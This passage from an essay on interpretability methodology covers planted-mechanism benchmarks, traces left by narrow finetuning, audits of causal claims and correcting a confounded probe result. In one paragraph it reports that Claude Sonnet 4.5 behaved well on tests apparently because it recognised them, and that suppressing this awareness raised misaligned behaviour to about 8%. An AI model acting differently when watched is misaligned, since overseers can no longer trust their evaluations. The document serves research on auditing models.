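Error rates measured on artificial models are useful only if they carry over to natural ones, and there is good reason to doubt that they do, because compiled models are unusually tidy. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to reconstruct RASP programs from Tracr's weights. It recovered more than 30% of the programs exactly, and over 70% of its programs did the same thing as the originals. Nobody can recover such a program from an ordinary language model's weights.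 Lindner and colleagues made their models somewhat more realistic by compressing the variables into fewer dimensions, which forced some of them to overlap.

A less obvious problem with finetuned models is that narrow finetuning can leave traces of the training data in their activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 language models finetuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or bad medical advice. They ran each model and its original version on random web text, averaged the difference between their activations over the first few tokens, and used this difference to steer the finetuned model. The steered model wrote text resembling its finetuning data, even in reply to unrelated prompts.

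An AI agent that was given these results and could also send each model five prompts identified the general purpose of the finetuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39% of cases, although it could send 50 prompts. A tool tested on such models might therefore succeed by detecting a trace that a naturally learned behaviour would not leave.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. When they removed the difference from the activations, the models got worse at predicting their finetuning data, while two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text. As a remedy, they suggest mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average score no longer exceeded 2 on a five-point scale. But the mixing sometimes also made the models learn the intended false facts less well. They also found that ordinary chat training,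 which is much broader, leaves little or no detectable trace.

Developers of these benchmarks usually reply that failure on an easy test is still informative. A method that cannot find the only circuit in a tiny transformer, or a simple rule in a finetuned Gemma, is unlikely to cope with a frontier model. Geng and colleagues provide some evidence that the planted models are easier. When activations from other prompts replaced the missing components, their main score misranked 8.7% of pairs on InterpBench and 18.0% on the pretrained language models. The tasks also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

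This reply works only if the artificial model is easier for the method being tested, and it isn't always easier. Pando's SAE features came from dictionaries that Google had trained on Gemma's activations before the hidden rules existed. Such a dictionary may lack a feature for a rule that finetuning added later, though it might have one for a rule the model learned in its original training. The SAEs' failure is therefore good evidence against using a ready-made dictionary to audit a finetuned model, but weaker evidence against SAEs in general. The gradient methods avoided this problem because they needed no dictionary.

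More realistic training may not solve the problem, because the more freely a network learns a task, the less certain researchers can be about which mechanism it has learned. A practical compromise is to plant the same mechanism in several ways, such as compiling it, training a small network to implement it, and finetuning a language model on mixed data. If a method's error rate is similar across these versions, that rate is more likely to hold for a natural model. If it varies widely, researchers should use the highest error rate when calculating how strongly a positive result supports a finding.

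## What must a paper state for its claim to be judged?

Readers can make little use of an error rate measured on planted mechanisms if they can't tell which of a paper's claims rests on which method. Papers often leave this unclear, and they often don't make clear what conditions their results must meet to support the claim. Two groups published audits of these problems in 2026, and both proposed rules for what authors should state.

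### Assumptions that papers leave out

Suppose patients who took a drug recovered faster than patients who didn't. The difference measures the drug's effect only if doctors did not give it mainly to people who would have recovered quickly anyway. Economists call this kind of condition an identification assumption, and by convention they state it near the start of a paper. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. For example, activation patching identifies the route a network normally uses only if the patch does not activate a route that is normally idle. A large patching effect does not test this assumption, because activating an idle route can also produce a large effect.

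Lin and Liu call it "validation metric substitution" when a paper offers a good score, such as high faithfulness, in place of an identification assumption. To see how common this is, one coder applied a rubric to ten papers on circuits, patching, SAEs, probing and causal abstraction (matching a network to an algorithm). Two other coders then applied the same rubric to 30 papers. The table gives the results for the ten papers and the agreement between the two coders on the 30.

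| What the coders looked for | Ten papers | Agreement on 30 papers (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| An abstract that makes a causal claim and says what identifies it | 0 | 0.56 |
| A section listing identification assumptions | 0, though 6 discussed some | 0.26 |
| A test that could falsify an assumption | 0, though 3 had a partial one | 0.52 |
| A score offered in place of an assumption | 5, and 3 more in part | 0.43 |

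Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On the second question the coders agreed about 57% of the papers, when chance alone would have produced about 42%.

Lin and Liu consider their most robust finding to be that none of the 30 papers has an assumptions section. But the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, so they would have missed an assumptions section in the main text. The remaining evidence is the ten papers that Lin and Liu chose deliberately. Even if those had been chosen at random, finding no such section in ten papers would be compatible with about a quarter of all papers having one.

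The number of substituted scores is also uncertain, at 19 or 26 of the 30 depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. When another person recoded the papers, κ against the stricter set of codes was only 0.25 for this question and 0.08 for the one about assumptions. Lin and Liu argue that disagreement about assumptions strengthens their case because it suggests that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but a vague rubric would produce the same disagreement.

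The audit suggests that authors rarely separate a score from the assumptions behind it. Across the ten papers, only Makelov and colleagues and Canby and colleagues did so clearly, and both groups set out to expose failures of a method. Lin and Liu are less fair when they criticize the 2023 paper on the IOI circuit for not addressing Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel routes, because by their own account that concern came a year later.

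### Wording and Pearl's ladder

An author can state every assumption and still describe the result too strongly. Joshi and colleagues looked for such overstatement using Pearl's causal hierarchy, whose levels are association, intervention and counterfactual. Probing gives evidence at the level of association, and patching and steering give evidence at the level of intervention.

The last two rungs are easy to confuse, but an intervention result is usually an average over many reviews, while a counterfactual concerns a single review. If half the verdicts are favourable both before and after steering, every verdict may have flipped or none may have changed. A researcher can find out by running the network on each review with and without steering. In medicine the equivalent question is often impossible to settle, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. Claims that a component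 is necessary, or that it is *the* mechanism, are harder to establish because they also depend on what else the researcher holds fixed and which alternatives the evidence rules out.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, read the papers, extracted the claims and assigned one rung to each claim's method and another to its wording, with some human oversight. The score was

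gap = max(0, rung of the wording − rung of the method)

A probing result described as "decodable" has a gap of 0, while the same result described with "encodes" has a gap of 2. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of one rung and 23 had a gap of two. So 53.5% (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%) used wording that can suggest more than the method supports. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space is not a good explanation. The rate averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied papers.

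These figures depend heavily on the annotator. When seven language models classified the same claims, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. That range is wider than the confidence interval, which covers only the sampling of papers. Claude Opus 4.5 itself produced a rate of 41.9% with a fixed prompt. Agreement on which rung the wording belonged to was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. They also had 43 claims checked against the original papers, and 16% needed corrections.

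The coding rules are not entirely consistent either. The codebook puts "encodes" on the third rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" on the first. A probing result worded according to the checklist would have been given a gap of two. If all 23 two-rung gaps arose this way, removing them would lower the overall rate to 41%. The codebook also counts "the circuit", after a patching experiment, as one rung too high, although the paper says elsewhere that uniqueness is not a matter of rungs. It also treats "may encode" as equivalent to "encodes".

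Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. The study supports the more modest conclusion that claims are often worded more strongly than the method justifies, though nobody yet knows whether this happens in a third of claims or two thirds.

### What the proposed standards require

Under Lin and Liu's protocol, authors would state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, which identification strategy supports it. In the main text, they would number their assumptions, give the evidence for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if one failed. They would also provide a test or sensitivity analysis for each core assumption, or at least state what finding would count against it.

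Joshi and colleagues' checklist is mainly about matching a paper's wording to its evidence. Authors state the quantity they measured and the rungs of their method and claim. If the claim is on a higher rung than the method, they run a stronger experiment or choose a weaker verb. They also list the alternatives they haven't ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and where the result stops applying.

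The reporting steps in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* require more measurement. Researchers first specify the target, which includes the behaviour, the inputs, the questions an explanation has to answer and the kinds of explanation allowed. They then report the residual error, which is the error that remains in the chosen explanation's answers to those questions. If several explanations fit equally well, they report all of them. They also give the uncertainty (for example, across seeds and datasets), compare the result with computational nulls, and state the scope of the claim. Much of this takes little compute, because researchers can resample stored activations without running the network again.

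A reader also needs enough detail to check the statements. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends including negative controls in the design and publishing the exact interventions, thresholds, datasets and code in a structured format, so that an auditor can recompute the statistics.

### A paper with one confounded method

In an invented paper on the film-review network, a probe, an SAE feature and a steering experiment all support the claim that the network represents the reviewer's judgement. The probe is detecting the row of stars, but the authors haven't noticed.

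Lin and Liu's protocol would help if the authors stated the assumption that fails, namely that nothing else the network can read varies with the labels. A reviewer could then look at one of the pages and see the stars. But Lin and Liu's list for probing omits this assumption. It covers whether the concept occupies a small part of the activations, whether ablation removes all of it, and whether the change in behaviour reflects the concept. They do not present the list as fixed, but authors who copied it could comply with the protocol without mentioning the stars.

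Under the checklist, "the network represents the reviewer's judgement" would become "a probe can decode the reviewer's judgement". This weaker sentence is an improvement but is still misleading, because the probe's evidence about stars is at the same level as its evidence about judgement. The item on alternatives is more likely to help, since its example is a probe that may exploit text length. A grading scheme by Lamsiyah and colleagues has a similar gap. Under that scheme, a predictor tested on held-out data against a relevant baseline counts as moderate evidence, and a check for confounding is required only for the stronger grade.

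When the steps from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* are applied to the earlier example of the star-reading probe, the outcome depends on the target. The probe misclassified 1.3% of the original reviews and 91% of those with reversed stars. Its residual error is therefore 1.3% if the target covers only the original website, and 46% if half the questions concern reversed reviews. Tests with shuffled labels and random weights would not reveal that the probe relies on the stars. The requirement to report every explanation that fits might reveal this, because "judgement" and "star rating" fit the original reviews equally well.

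Each standard still relies on somebody thinking of the stars as a possible spurious signal. None of the three requires authors to state which data, labels or directions their methods share, so a reader could not tell how much of the other evidence depends on the probe. A short table of methods and shared items, as in the dependency check described earlier, would provide this information.

### Correcting the claim

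If a control exposes the probe after publication, the authors could correct the paper in four steps:

1. Identify every claim that used the method. This includes indirect uses, such as a steering vector taken from the probe, a layer chosen for its probe accuracy or an SAE feature selected with the same labels.
2. Rerun the other methods on data free of the confound. Steering vectors and feature choices have to come from the new data too, or they may bring the confound with them.
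3. Restate the claim at the strength that survives. A failed probe is not evidence that the claim is false, only that this support for it is gone.
4. Publish the failed control, including its data and scores. Other groups may have used the same reviews, and omitting a failure makes the remaining agreement look stronger than it is.

Here is the invented paper's original abstract:

> Film-review classifiers represent a reviewer's overall judgement. A linear probe at layer 8 recovers this judgement with 98.7% accuracy, a sparse autoencoder feature tracks it, and steering along the probe's direction changes 41% of verdicts. Three independent methods therefore identify the mechanism the network uses to judge reviews.

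The probe supplied the steering direction, and its labels picked out the SAE feature, so the problem affects every sentence. The authors collect reviews in which favourable and unfavourable texts appear equally often with each star rating. On these reviews the SAE feature follows the stars. A retrained probe still recovers the judgement, though less accurately, and a steering vector built from the new reviews has a smaller effect. The corrected abstract might be:

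> In one film-review classifier, a linear probe at layer 8 decodes the reviewer's judgement with 84.1% accuracy on reviews whose star ratings vary independently of the text. Adding a direction derived from the same reviews changes 12% of verdicts, compared with 2% for random directions of equal length. These results do not show that the network uses this direction on ordinary reviews. The probe in an earlier version relied mainly on the star ratings, as its accuracy fell from 98.7% to 9.0% when the stars contradicted the text. The sparse autoencoder feature in that version also tracked the stars, so it no longer supports the claim.

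The new abstract uses "decode" for the probe and "changes" for steering, so each verb matches its method. It no longer mentions a mechanism, because the authors tested neither the normal route to the verdict nor any alternative. They would have had to drop "mechanism" even if all three methods had passed on the balanced reviews. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that researchers should not assign a meaning to a component without matched interventional tests, even if it matters to behaviour, contains decodable information and passes a test of reversible ablation.

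Sometimes nobody can build data free of the confound, for instance because the original texts are private. The authors should then state what remains possible. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends reporting such results as bounded evidence and stating what they rule out and what is still compatible with them. For the film reviews, the authors could report "a direction that contains the judgement, the star rating or both".

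### Judging explanations by usefulness

Some researchers think interpretability should be judged by what it helps people do. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explains why it turned away from reverse-engineering whole networks. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, objective tasks chosen to track a real goal. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, which the team attributes to the model recognising the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. An auditor would want to know about this increase whether or not the vector isolates a concept of being tested.

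The team also cites its own work on SAEs, which occupied much of its 2024. It judged progress by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, but now thinks it learned far more from proxy tasks. For example, its prediction that probes built on a few SAE features would generalise better to unfamiliar data turned out to be largely false.

A separate objection to reporting rules is that researchers who are still looking for a hypothesis cannot list the assumptions behind it. People who propose standards mostly accept this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses, and Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist is not meant to discourage exploration. Lin and Liu apply their protocol only when a paper uses causal language. They also acknowledge that assumption sections could become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers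 learn to tell real assumptions from perfunctory ones. The exemption seems right as long as the paper does not then present its hypothesis as an established finding, for example by claiming to have found the sentiment circuit.

There is a strong case for judging a tool by its usefulness when a paper claims only that the tool works, but that claim also needs a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a usefulness benchmark without a null can also produce false discoveries. If random vectors, or a vector for benchmark format, also raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour to 8%, the audit would still have uncovered that behaviour, but it would not have shown that the model had behaved well because it recognised the tests.

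The choice of baseline can also change whether a tool looks useful. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a study in which SAE-based classifiers compared well with classifiers trained on the last token's activations. In another study, SAE probes lost some of their apparent advantage when the researchers also compared them with ordinary probes that combined activations from many tokens. The prompt matters too. In one experiment on sentiment circuits in Gemma-2-2B, F1 score rose by 37.19 points with one prompt template and 2.96 with another.

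DeepMind's team also calls for baselines in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends trying simple methods such as prompting first and designing new ones only when those have failed. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that comparing methods against baselines favours work that improves a metric over work that produces understanding. That may be a good reason to fund research that performs worse than a simple baseline, but a paper that claims its tool is useful still has to report the comparison.

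Joshi and colleagues add that success on a proxy task carries over to the real goal only if the task rules out explanations that would pass it but fail at the goal. For example, a model that classifies reviews by detecting printed stars does very well until the website stops printing them. A paper that recommended this model purely for its accuracy would still need to report its accuracy on pages without stars.
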